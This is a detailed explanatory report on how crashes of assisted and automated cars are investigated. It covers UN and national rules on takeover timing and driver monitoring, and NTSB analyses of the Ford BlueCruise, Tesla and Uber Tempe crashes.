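Drivers of Level 2 cars are not guaranteed a set amount of warning time. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) states that responsibility never transfers to the system. If the system detects that it has reached a limit, it must alert the driver immediately and withdraw its assistance in a controllable way. If it detects a limit ahead, it must alert the driver with "appropriate lead time", which the Regulation does not define in seconds.

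Both duties depend on detection. Manufacturers may sell a system that cannot detect some of its own limits if they document those limits and satisfy the approval authority that the system can still operate safely. The system must "aim to" avoid a collision whose risk it has detected, a phrase that UNECE uses only for duties that a system may not always be able to fulfil. A Level 2 car that drives into a stopped vehicle without warning the driver has therefore not necessarily breached the Regulation.

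Most of the precise timings concern the driver's attention. The table gives the latest time for each alert at speeds above 10 km/h, as set in the original 2024 text. Manufacturers can warn sooner or skip stages.

| Response | Hands off the wheel | Eyes off the road |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car confirms that the driver is not looking away | 5 seconds |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 10 seconds after the first | 3 seconds after the first |
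| Instruction to take direct control | None specified | 5 seconds after the stronger request |
| Car starts bringing itself to a safe stop | 10 seconds after the stronger request | 10 seconds after the stronger request |

A driver who looks away and ignores every warning could therefore travel for 18 seconds, or 650 metres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop. If this happens more than once, the manufacturer must have a way to disable the system for the rest of the trip.

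A driver can count as visually engaged again after looking back at the road for 200 milliseconds, although the manufacturer must require longer where the situation calls for it and must have a strategy for repeated short glances away. UNECE also acknowledges that monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else, so an empty alert log is weak evidence that a driver was paying attention before a crash.

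A first series of amendments, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), has since allowed some systems to omit hands-on requests and start manoeuvres themselves. Germany, the Netherlands and the UK then proposed that hands-free systems approved under an older steering regulation must meet these newer requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2025).

The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted a draft second series in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for a vote in June. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records objections from China and Norway. China asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and the chair of the drafting group answered that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. Norway welcomed the tougher driver monitoring but worried that more hands-free driving and more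 manoeuvres started by the system would bring Level 2 too close to automated driving.

Norway's worry is reasonable, because the better a car drives, the less there is to keep its driver alert. The introduction to Regulation 171 also warns that good systems encourage drivers to supervise less.

Drafts from spring 2026 would extend hands-free driving to "highway-like" roads, which have no marked pedestrian crossings, rail crossings or level junctions. GlobalAutoRegs gives a maximum speed of 130 km/h for this use. China objected that the category does not fit the Chinese road classification, and Norway asked what the safety benefit would be. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another proposed change would let a driver look at the dashboard for up to three seconds before this counted as looking away. The 2024 text does not count the dashboard as part of the driving scene.

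Two Level 2 cars on the same road may therefore have been subject to different rules. Fifteen seconds without a hands-on request would suggest a breach if the car was approved under the original text, but might be normal under a later series. Investigators have to establish the software version and the approval it belongs to before they can learn much from the alert log.

### The UN rules of 2026

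Regulation 185 and the matching Global Technical Regulation cover automated driving with and without a fallback user, and rely much less on fixed timings than Regulation 157 does. A manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and its evidence must cover fallback strategies and how the system interacts with its users (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

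*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft global text's performance requirements as qualitative. One requires the system to tell a user immediately whether an attempt to activate it has succeeded. This matters after a crash because if the user wrongly believed the car was driving itself, nobody may have been driving.

The rules keep the principle that the system should check a fallback user's attention before relying on that person. Corrections from May 2026 refer to the user's gaze towards "the driving task relevant area", wording close to that of Regulation 171. If nobody takes over, the system must fall back to a "mitigated risk condition", which normally means a stop. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafters replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this term in a table annexed to the UN Regulation. The new term is more accurate, because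 stopping in a motorway lane reduces some risks but leaves a risk that few people would call minimal.

One familiar number remains in the equivalent table of the Global Technical Regulation, where the May corrections set the deceleration for the fallback at 4 m/s², according to GlobalAutoRegs. Because the approach to the length of the handover is qualitative, an investigator may have to look in the manufacturer's safety case for the time it promised the user and its reasons for choosing that time. The promised time could differ between two cars approved under the same Regulation.

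If a vehicle has no fallback user, its software must always reach the mitigated risk condition without help from an occupant. The vehicle may not even have a steering wheel. ERTICO notes that the World Forum amended about ninety other vehicle regulations at the same session, partly to accommodate designs with no driver controls. After a driverless taxi crash, investigators would not expect to find a takeover request in the log. They can learn more from when the software detected that it could not continue and whether it selected a sensible place to stop.

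These provisions will probably change. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafting group has asked for authority to amend both texts in a second phase, with at least two rounds of changes.

### When responsibility returns to the driver

Vehicle regulations bind manufacturers, while national law determines what a takeover request means for the person who receives it. Britain and Germany have different rules on this.

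The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which covers Great Britain, calls the fallback user a "user-in-charge". While an authorised self-driving feature is on, this person is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives. A takeover request starts a transition period, and the immunity lasts until that period ends or the person takes control. After that, the person is legally responsible as a driver, even if they have not taken control.

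The Act does not set the period in seconds. The conditions of each feature's authorisation must give the user enough time to prepare, and the car must be able to keep driving safely and legally in the meantime. It must also deal safely with a user who never responds. The company behind the feature, which the Act calls an authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the feature drives. A licensed operator must oversee a vehicle that has no user-in-charge.

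In June 2025 the government said it planned to have the whole Act in effect in the second half of 2027. Britain already has a separate process for listing self-driving vehicles. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a Regulation 157 system as performing the driving task instead of the driver. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a listed car must compensate people injured while the car was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

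German law leaves more responsibility with the person in the seat. Under the 2017 amendments to the Road Traffic Act, someone who activates a Level 3 system is still legally the driver. Section 1b allows the driver to turn away from the traffic, but only while staying alert enough to take back control. The driver must do so "without delay" when the system issues a takeover request, which in German law means without *culpable* delay. The same duty applies without a request if obvious circumstances, perhaps a burst tyre, show that the system can no longer operate as intended.

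Suppose a car crashes six seconds after a takeover request and the driver has not reacted. If the authorised transition period were ten seconds, a British user-in-charge would still be immune from prosecution for the way the car was driving. A German court would ask whether the six-second delay was culpable, which could depend on how clear the warning was and what the driver was doing.

The British line is easier to apply but requires precise timing data. If a log records only whole seconds, the true interval between a request and a collision could be almost a second longer or shorter than the logged one, so a crash near the end of the transition period might fall on either side of the line.

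If the car made no takeover request before the crash, as with the van, the British user-in-charge would normally have committed no driving offence. The German driver would also have a good defence unless the problem was obvious. An injured person could still claim against the car's keeper, who under German law is liable for harm from the vehicle's operation even if not at fault.

Germany amended the Act again in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in defined operating areas. A "technical supervisor", who may work remotely, must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, and the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

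### Can a distracted person take over in ten seconds?

Critics of Level 3 object that the rules invite a person to stop watching the road and then rely on that person to take over at short notice. A driver can grasp the wheel and look up quickly, but may need much longer to work out which lanes are free, how fast the car behind is approaching and why the software is handing back control. Laboratory experiments have measured these delays, but the text of Regulation 157 supports the objection even without them. It lets the system stop driving once the driver is holding the wheel and shows one sign of attention, neither of which proves that the driver understands the situation.

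Under Regulation 157, safety must not depend on the driver responding. The system drives throughout the transition phase and handles any emergencies. The driver has ten seconds to take over, and if they don't, the system should bring the car to a controlled stop.

This works well for a driver who does nothing, but less well for one who responds too soon. A driver who is startled by the alarm, takes the wheel after three seconds and looks ahead can end automated driving with seven seconds unused. The car must not continue in a Level 2 mode, so an unprepared driver suddenly has to do all the driving. The attention check, the fading steering support and emergency braking all reduce the danger, but none of them can detect whether the driver has noticed a motorcycle in the next lane.

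The stop is itself risky, because a car that can't reach the hard shoulder will stop in a live motorway lane with its hazard lights on, and the drivers and automated cars behind will have to avoid it. The rules make this less likely by requiring systems that exceed 60 km/h to be able to change lanes, but there may be no gap in the traffic or no shoulder to stop on.

The rules are weakest after a severe failure. UNECE accepts that the system may then no longer be able to meet the Regulation's requirements, and asks it to "aim at" a safe transition to the driver. The system can start the minimal risk manoeuvre at once, using whatever braking and steering still work. These failures should be very rare, but they are when a competent driver is most needed, and the driver may have been watching a film until a second before.

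## Investigations of cars that a driver was meant to supervise

The driver of a Level 2 car is not guaranteed ten seconds to take over, and the car may drive into an obstacle without warning. After such a crash, investigators need to know what the software detected and where the driver was looking in the same few seconds. NTSB's March 2026 report on the fatal Ford crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia has data on the driver's gaze in both cases, but only the Philadelphia car recorded what its sensors detected.

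Two 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-Es crashed in early 2024 while running version 1.0 of BlueCruise in hands-free mode, both at night and on dry roads. In San Antonio, on 24 February, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra at 72.4 mph in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit. The Elantra's driver had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help, and the drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died. Neither Mach-E driver braked or swerved, and neither Mach-E braked automatically.

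### Three modules and two data programmes

Each Ford had three modules for storing crash data and also belonged to two programmes that sent data wirelessly to the company.

| Record | Readings | Period covered by design | Who retrieved or held the data | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag module | Speed and pedals 5 times a second, steering 10 times | 5 seconds before impact | Local police | Complete | Complete |
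| Driver-monitoring module | 5 times a second, plus one photograph of the driver | 5 seconds before impact to 1 second after | Ford, working with the system's supplier | Complete | Complete |
| BlueCruise module | 5 times a second, plus one forward image a second | 2 seconds before impact to 3.8 seconds after | Ford | Nothing | Complete before impact, mostly invalid after |
| Telematic One | Once a second | Driving on approved highways | Ford | About 10 minutes, ending 5½ minutes before impact | Nothing from the trip |
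| Telematic Two | When a driver-monitoring value changed | Driving with BlueCruise on | Ford | From 25 minutes to 6 seconds before impact | From 16 minutes to 23 seconds before impact |

Data from the airbag modules showed that both cars had held a nearly constant speed and that neither driver had touched a pedal in the last five seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars but had not issued a braking request in either. Because Ford stored the setting and the request separately, investigators could rule out that a driver had turned emergency braking off.

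For San Antonio, NTSB infers from the absence of a request that the system had detected no hazard. The data don't establish this. In Philadelphia the airbag module also recorded no request, yet the car had detected the stationary Elantra, but with too little confidence to brake. The San Antonio car might also have detected the Honda with too little confidence to brake.

The driver-monitoring module stores data only while BlueCruise is on, so its record of the crash is also evidence that BlueCruise was in use. Ford had to get a special tool from the supplier to read the data. The NTSB said that without Ford's help, its investigators and the police could not even have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

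The BlueCruise module was the only module designed to record what the sensors had detected, and the one from the San Antonio crash contained no data. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but police footage shows its hazard lights flashing after the crash. A loss of power to the module alone would fit both the missing data and the flashing lights, but NTSB could not determine the cause.

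That left investigators with no direct evidence of whether the car had detected the Honda, so they used older methods to fill in some of the missing information. Neither the Ford driver nor a witness who had just swerved around the Honda remembered seeing any lights on it. NTSB's laboratory found a stretched filament in the Honda's bulbs, which happens when a bulb is lit and hot during a violent jolt, so either a brake light or a parking light must have been on. The Honda was too old for investigators to download its airbag data.

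The telematics data covered some of the earlier minutes. In San Antonio, Telematic One recorded two alerts telling the driver to put his hands on the wheel as the car left hands-free mode, and he responded to each within two seconds. Telematic Two recorded two alerts telling him to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. In Philadelphia, Telematic Two recorded one alert to look at the road, 26 seconds before impact.

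The Philadelphia car also started an automatic emergency call about two seconds after the crash. The recorded message would have given the crash speed as 64 mph, about 8 mph below the airbag module's figure, perhaps because the car took the lower reading just after the impact. The police report put the crash at 3:20 a.m., while the car's data put it at 3:16. NTSB had to align the telematics timestamps with the driver-monitoring module's clock to work out when the alerts came relative to the impact.

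### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

The table combines the BlueCruise module's readings with the Elantra's approximate distance, worked out from the Ford's speed.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Elantra | Lead vehicle in the log | Forward camera image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 s | 64 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and 4.65 m to the right | Vehicle lights or reflectors in the distance |
| 1.8 s | 57 m | Moving, 71 m ahead and 5.05 m to the right | None taken |
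| 1.6 to 0.6 s | 51 to 19 m | No vehicle | Elantra visible at 1.0 s, about 30 m away |
| 0.4 s | 13 m | Stationary, 15 m ahead and 0.45 m to the left | None taken |
| 0.2 s | 6 m | Stationary, 8 m ahead and 0.75 m to the left | None taken |
| 0 s | Impact | Stationary, with a collision warning requested | Elantra directly ahead |

NTSB identifies the moving vehicle in the first two readings as a Hyundai Genesis that had swerved around the stopped cars moments earlier. The log does not identify the vehicle, but the inference is strong. The logged position is in the middle lane just beyond the Elantra, and tyre marks show that the Genesis passed through that area. The moving vehicle was not the Elantra, whose airbag module recorded 0 mph for at least the five seconds before the crash.

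The Genesis's speed is less certain. The module calculated a time to collision of 7.3 seconds at a distance of 71 metres, which implies that the Ford was closing at about 22 mph and the Genesis was travelling at 48 or 49 mph. At that closing speed, the gap should have shrunk by almost two metres by the next reading, but the logged distance was still 71 metres.

The log contains no vehicle for the next six readings, during which the Ford closed from about 51 metres to 19. The image from one second before impact shows the Elantra in the lane ahead, with what looks like a person standing beside it. The Elantra was therefore in the camera's view during at least part of those readings, but the camera software registered no threat. The module stores only the lead vehicle, so the software might have been tracking the Elantra without treating it as the vehicle ahead.

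The stationary car appears only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, while emergency braking requires 5. If the Ford had braked fully from that moment at 1 g, which NTSB treats as achievable for a car like this on a dry, level road, it would have lost 8.8 mph in 0.4 seconds and still hit the Elantra at about 63 mph. Allowing for the slight delay in impact and the roughly 0.2 seconds the brakes need to reach full force, the Ford would have lost just under 9 mph over the logged 15 metres.

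The readings with no vehicle probably mattered more than the zero confidence. On the same assumptions, stopping from 71 mph takes about 55 metres, so the car needed to start braking about 1.7 seconds before impact. If it had started one second before impact, it would have hit the Elantra at about 47 mph.

NTSB infers that only the radar detected the Elantra. If so, that signal alone may not have been enough to trigger braking, because radar can falsely register bridges and other fixed structures as obstacles.

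Two seconds of data were also too few to establish when the Genesis moved out of the way. Investigators calculated from the shape of the road that a driver with nothing in front could have seen the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away, which is about 5 seconds at 71 mph or 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph limit. The Genesis blocked the view for an unknown part of that time. NTSB nevertheless concludes that the driver had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and start to avoid it. That conclusion is easier to defend for a driver at 45 mph than for one at 72 mph, who might have had only a couple of seconds.

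Ford offers a version of cruise control that reads speed limits and lets the driver set a tolerance of up to 20 mph above them. The car also did not record whether this function was on or what speed limit it had detected. NTSB reasons that the function was off, because the car was travelling more than 20 mph above the posted limit of 45 mph. This assumes that the camera had read the roadworks signs. The car's map still gave the normal limit of 55 mph, which would have allowed up to 75 mph with this function. The signs were large, numerous and clearly visible, so the camera should have read them, but the data cannot confirm that it did.

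The log also doesn't show whether the car sounded the warning it requested in the last 0.2 seconds. That hardly matters here, because no one could have reacted in that time. In a crash with a two-second warning, the same omission could leave investigators unable to tell whether the driver ignored an alarm or never heard one.

### How both drivers passed as attentive

Both driver-monitoring modules rated the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence in San Antonio and high confidence in Philadelphia.

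In those five seconds, the San Antonio driver looked at the central screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. That is four seconds on the screen and one on the road. Readings were taken five times a second, so the final glance is a single reading and could have lasted anything up to almost 0.4 seconds. The module's only photograph, from two seconds before impact, shows his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. That would fit someone looking down at a screen, but it can't be told from a blink in a single frame.

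Ford defined distraction as looking away from the road continuously for more than five seconds. A single 0.2-second observation of the driver looking ahead normally reset the timer. A driver could therefore repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance up for 0.2 without triggering an alert. At 75 mph, the car would travel about 160 metres during each look away. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen each lasted less than two seconds, which is well below Ford's threshold and within the maximum in NHTSA's guidelines for in-car displays.

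Telematics recorded two earlier alerts, each of which meant that the driver had looked away from the road for at least five seconds, and possibly eight, because the timing depends on where the driver is looking. NTSB adds these periods to the final four seconds and concludes that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. However, the first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the gaze that triggered it came before those 30 seconds. The total better fits the last 34 to 37 seconds, and it leaves out any shorter glances away from the road between the alerts.

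The second alert came eight seconds before impact, when the Honda was about 270 metres ahead on a straight, lit road. Within three seconds the driver was looking at the screen. He later told Ford he had been "definitely paying attention to the road", but acknowledged he might have glanced at the navigation directions. Through his lawyer, he declined an interview with the NTSB.

A laboratory study that NTSB cites (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) suggests why such short glances at the road were not enough. People watched brief clips of driving scenes, and when only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed even sudden, obvious ones 57% of the time. A stationary car is harder to judge, because in light traffic at night the main cue is that it slowly grows larger. This laboratory result supports the board's explanation but doesn't establish what this driver saw.

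In the Philadelphia crash, the log shows the driver's gaze on the windscreen for the full five seconds. The photograph shows her facing forward with both eyes open and her forearms apparently resting on the steering wheel. In her left hand is a dark object with a straight lower edge, which resembles a phone. Without the photograph, she would have looked like an attentive driver who failed to react.

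The monitoring camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. The software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze and matches it to a zone of the car. If the driver holds a phone in the line of sight to the road, the estimated direction is much the same whether the driver is looking at the phone or the road.

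In November 2024, NTSB tested this at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan, using a stationary Mach-E of the same model year. Investigators adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the crash photograph, then placed a volunteer in the same position with a six-by-three-inch phone. He looked at markers on and just below the windscreen and at the phone, while an external display showed the zone the software had chosen. They repeated the test with the phone held upright, held sideways and removed.

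The software classed both looks at the phone as "Front Windshield", the only zone that counts as attentive. When the volunteer looked at the top of the steering wheel with no phone there, the software correctly classed the look as directed at the instruments. It was also correct for most of the markers below the windscreen, though with the phone held sideways it switched between two zones for one of them. Investigators had placed the markers at least 2.6 inches from the edge of the zone to allow for the camera's maximum error of 4.1 degrees.

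The test was small, with 15 looks by one volunteer, who was three inches taller than the driver. It is good evidence that the system would have let a driver use a phone in that position without an alert, but it does not prove that the Philadelphia driver was doing so. Neither the board nor the police could obtain data from her phone. Her call records, which would not show app use, list five incoming calls of two to five seconds each in the hour before the crash and one outgoing call of five seconds, nine minutes before it.

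The driver had also been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash measured 0.126 g/dL of alcohol in her blood serum. NTSB divided this by 1.2 to convert it to an approximate whole-blood level, then added back what her body would have eliminated since the crash. This gave an estimate of 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. A later test also found cannabis. The phone, the alcohol or both could explain her failure to react, and the gaze data cannot show which.

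Ford did not design the monitoring camera to detect drowsiness or impairment. A separate feature checks the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only while a person is steering. With BlueCruise on, the software was steering, so this feature could not check her for drowsiness.

### The causes and what should change

NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond to the Honda because of distraction, likely from the navigation display. It attributed this to overreliance on BlueCruise. It listed the inability of the car's systems to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. Another was the Honda's position in the middle lane, where its driver may have stopped because he was drunk, with a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming intoxication.

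The board found that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, likely by a phone. It again cited overreliance on the system and also misuse of it. Her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, contributed to the crash, as did Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limit function properly with BlueCruise, which allowed that speed even in roadworks.

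The board's two lists of causes do not reflect the strength of the data on detection. For San Antonio, the board included a failure to detect the stationary car, though the module that would have recorded detection was empty. The Philadelphia log shows that the car listed the Elantra far too late, but the causes given for that crash do not mention detection.

The NTSB criticized Ford more for design than for malfunction. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current braking systems based on cameras and radar to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at night and at highway speed. The owner's manual says vehicle detection works up to the car's maximum speed but warns that it may perform less well in poor conditions. The NTSB called this information "somewhat conflicting".

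The board addressed two of its recommendations to Ford. The first is to change driver monitoring in new cars so that it adds up short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and alerts the driver sooner. The second is to require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to limit how far above the speed limit the car may travel, depending on traffic and how complex the road is.

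NTSB also asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. It wanted NHTSA to require a telematics system that notifies the manufacturer of serious crashes too, because Ford had learned of these two crashes only weeks after they happened. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines for designing Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds. NTSB (2026) followed with a letter to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy on 14 April.

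The recommendation that bears most directly on future investigations is to add automation data to Part 563, the US rule on event data recorders. The minimum list is:

- whether the system was available
- whether it was engaged, or refused to activate
- alerts to the driver
- faults in emergency braking, collision warning, driver monitoring, lane-keeping and the partial automation system

This would let police establish what the driver and the system were each doing without waiting for the manufacturer. It would not show what the software detected. If the San Antonio car had stored every item on the list, investigators would have known that BlueCruise was on, that the driver had received certain alerts and that the system had reported no fault, but not whether the system had detected the Honda. The minimum also leaves out the most informative data from Philadelphia: the lead vehicle, its distance,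 the confidence value and the camera images.

The NTSB has been asking for automation data since its 2017 report on a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida. NHTSA's plans for 2024 included a first step towards adding such data to the rule, but the agency dropped that step in 2025. The NTSB closed its earlier recommendations, judging the action taken on them unacceptable, and gave its new recommendation on recording the status "Open—Unacceptable Response" from the start.

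A separate US rule may reduce crashes of this kind. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, requires emergency braking to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, the braking must activate, but the rule does not specify how much it must slow the car. NTSB calculates that a car at 74 mph that began braking 146 feet away would hit at about 39 mph. It cites a 2020 study by Doecke and colleagues in which the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% at the higher speed and less than 1% at the lower. A car could comply with the rule and still begin braking much closer than 146 feet.

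Ford stressed in its reply, which KVIA published in a CNN report, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. Ford's point about defects is compatible with most of the board's findings, because a system can work as intended and still be badly designed for inattentive drivers, but it does not explain why the BlueCruise module in San Antonio was empty. Prosecutors later charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case still had no trial date when the board published its findings.

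### Mountain View, Anhui and Texas

Investigators of the Mountain View crash had good evidence from the driver's phone but none from a camera on his face, almost the reverse of the Philadelphia case. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system, steered out of its lane on a California highway and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The car's data showed that it sped up from 62 to about 71 mph in the last three seconds, with no braking, and detected no hands on the wheel in the last six. These data established that the software had been steering and that the driver had not intervened.

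The car judged the driver's attention by the force on the steering wheel, which does not show where a driver is looking, so investigators examined his phone. The NTSB describes him as playing a game on it while Autopilot was on. The phone's logs show that the game was in use during the trip, but not how closely he was following it at the moment of the crash.

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier at a motorway roadworks site in China's Anhui province, and three people died. The main uncertainty is how long the driver had to react. According to a timeline Xiaomi published three days later, the car was travelling at 116 km/h under driver assistance when it warned of an obstacle at 22:44:24 and began to slow. The driver took over within about a second, and the impact came between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28.

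The warning therefore came roughly two to four seconds before the impact. At 116 km/h, a car travels 64 metres in two seconds and 129 in four, and it needs about 56 metres to stop with full braking on a dry road. A driver who took one second to react could have stopped in time with four seconds' warning but not with two. The timeline, which is the manufacturer's own account, shows that the driver responded but not why the software warned so late.

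In Texas in 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house, and the board found that the driver had overridden the driver-assistance system by pressing the accelerator. Pedal data can show whether the driver or the system commanded the speed, but not whether the driver meant to press that pedal. Investigators also need to establish exactly when an override occurred. In Philadelphia, the BlueCruise log changes from "No override" to "Override" 0.2 seconds after the impact, probably because the collision threw the driver against the controls. A half-second error in aligning the clocks could have placed that change before the impact and made it look as if she had prevented the car from braking.

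## Investigations of test vehicles and driverless taxis

NTSB had two seconds of readings on a single lead vehicle from the Philadelphia crash, and the module from the San Antonio crash was empty. Developers of driverless cars keep far more data because they need it to improve their software. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the company gave investigators sensor data, software decisions and video for all 39 minutes the car had spent on public roads, so investigators could identify which parts of the software had failed.

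Uber's car had an employee in the driver's seat to supervise the software. A driverless taxi has no such supervisor, but remote staff may answer questions that its software sends them, and investigators now examine those answers as well.

### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the final report on the crash. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was heading north on a lit road at about 45 mph, the speed limit. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the car's left, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

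The system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It predicted each object's path from its earlier positions (its tracking history) and an assumed goal. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the assumed goal was normally to continue along that lane. The system assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as stationary.

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. With only one position, it could not calculate the object's speed or direction. The table shows how often this happened.

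| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle, from radar | None, and outside the car's path | Estimated the object's speed |
| 5.2 s | Other, from lidar | Stationary | Treated it as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | Dropped the history |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Used the history, as the label had not changed |
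| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and other, switching several times | Stationary or along the left lane | Dropped the history at each switch |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | Dropped the history |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Used the history |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Dropped the history and planned to steer around the object |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Found steering no longer possible and began a one-second delay |
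| 0.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 s | | | Switched off when the operator turned the wheel |

The system therefore detected the woman early and tracked her until the crash, but never predicted that she would cross. Losing the history was part of the reason, but even when the label stayed the same long enough to build some up, the system predicted a path along the road because of the goal it assumed for her. The goals it could assign did not include crossing away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it had consistently classified that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

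When the radar first detected the pedestrian, the car was about 107 metres away and could have stopped before reaching her by braking gently, at 1.8 m/s². At 3.9 seconds before impact, it would have needed to brake at 2.7 m/s². By the time the software classed the situation as an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and would have needed to brake at 8.4 m/s².

### Why the car did not brake

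Uber had capped the system's braking at 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 m/s² per second. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software began what Uber called "action suppression", holding back its response for one second to give itself time to confirm the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to.

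After that second, the software would brake hard only if braking within the limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the vehicle gradually. It was not designed to brake hard to lessen an unavoidable impact. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay could be reasonable in an experimental system, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

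Removing the delay alone would have made only a modest difference. Uber's limits let braking build up by 5 m/s² every second to a maximum of 7 m/s², which takes 1.4 seconds, and the car had 1.2 seconds left. It would still have hit the woman at roughly 30 to 35 mph. Police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. Braking that hard from the same moment, with 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph or less. The four seconds of wrong predictions mattered more than either the delay or the limits, because they used up the time in which gentle braking would have been enough.

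The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was on. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between competing commands. Volvo's later simulations suggested that its system would have prevented the crash or greatly reduced the impact speed. Uber solved both technical problems before it resumed testing in December 2018. It also removed the one-second delay, let braking build up four times as fast, and changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes.

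### What Uber's data could not show

NTSB could identify the failing components from the log, but could not explain why the classifier kept changing its output. The reason may have been that the shape of a person pushing a bicycle does not exactly match that of a pedestrian or a cyclist. The log records the label at each moment and the sensor it came from, but not which features of the lidar data produced it. Investigators did not need that explanation, because software that stores an object's past positions can predict that it will cross the road even if the label is wrong.

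The investigators also depended on Uber for nearly all the evidence about perception. The Volvo's own modules stored some of the same data on the car's motion, and NTSB checked that the two sources agreed, but there was no second record of what the software had detected or planned. Uber supplied both the data and the playback from which the board built its timeline. Nothing in the board's account suggests that Uber withheld anything, but the board could not have found a gap in the object data by comparing speed records.

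Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than in the video from the car's forward cameras. The woman becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, which misleadingly makes the crash look almost impossible for a driver to avoid. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving the same car could see a similarly dressed colleague with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet from the impact site.

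### The operator's phone and the company's cameras

Uber's operators had to watch the road and the system, keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. They also had to report unusual events on a tablet. The system was designed to do all the driving on its mapped routes, but an operator had to watch as much as the driver of a Level 2 car does.

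The operator in Tempe told investigators that she had put her personal phone in her purse and was using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log shows she did not touch it in the 19 minutes before the crash. Video shows her placing a phone at the bottom of the centre console before the trip, and a streaming service's records show her account was playing a television programme throughout the drive.

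The NTSB's analysis of the cabin video found that she looked down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. In the almost three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The last look began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

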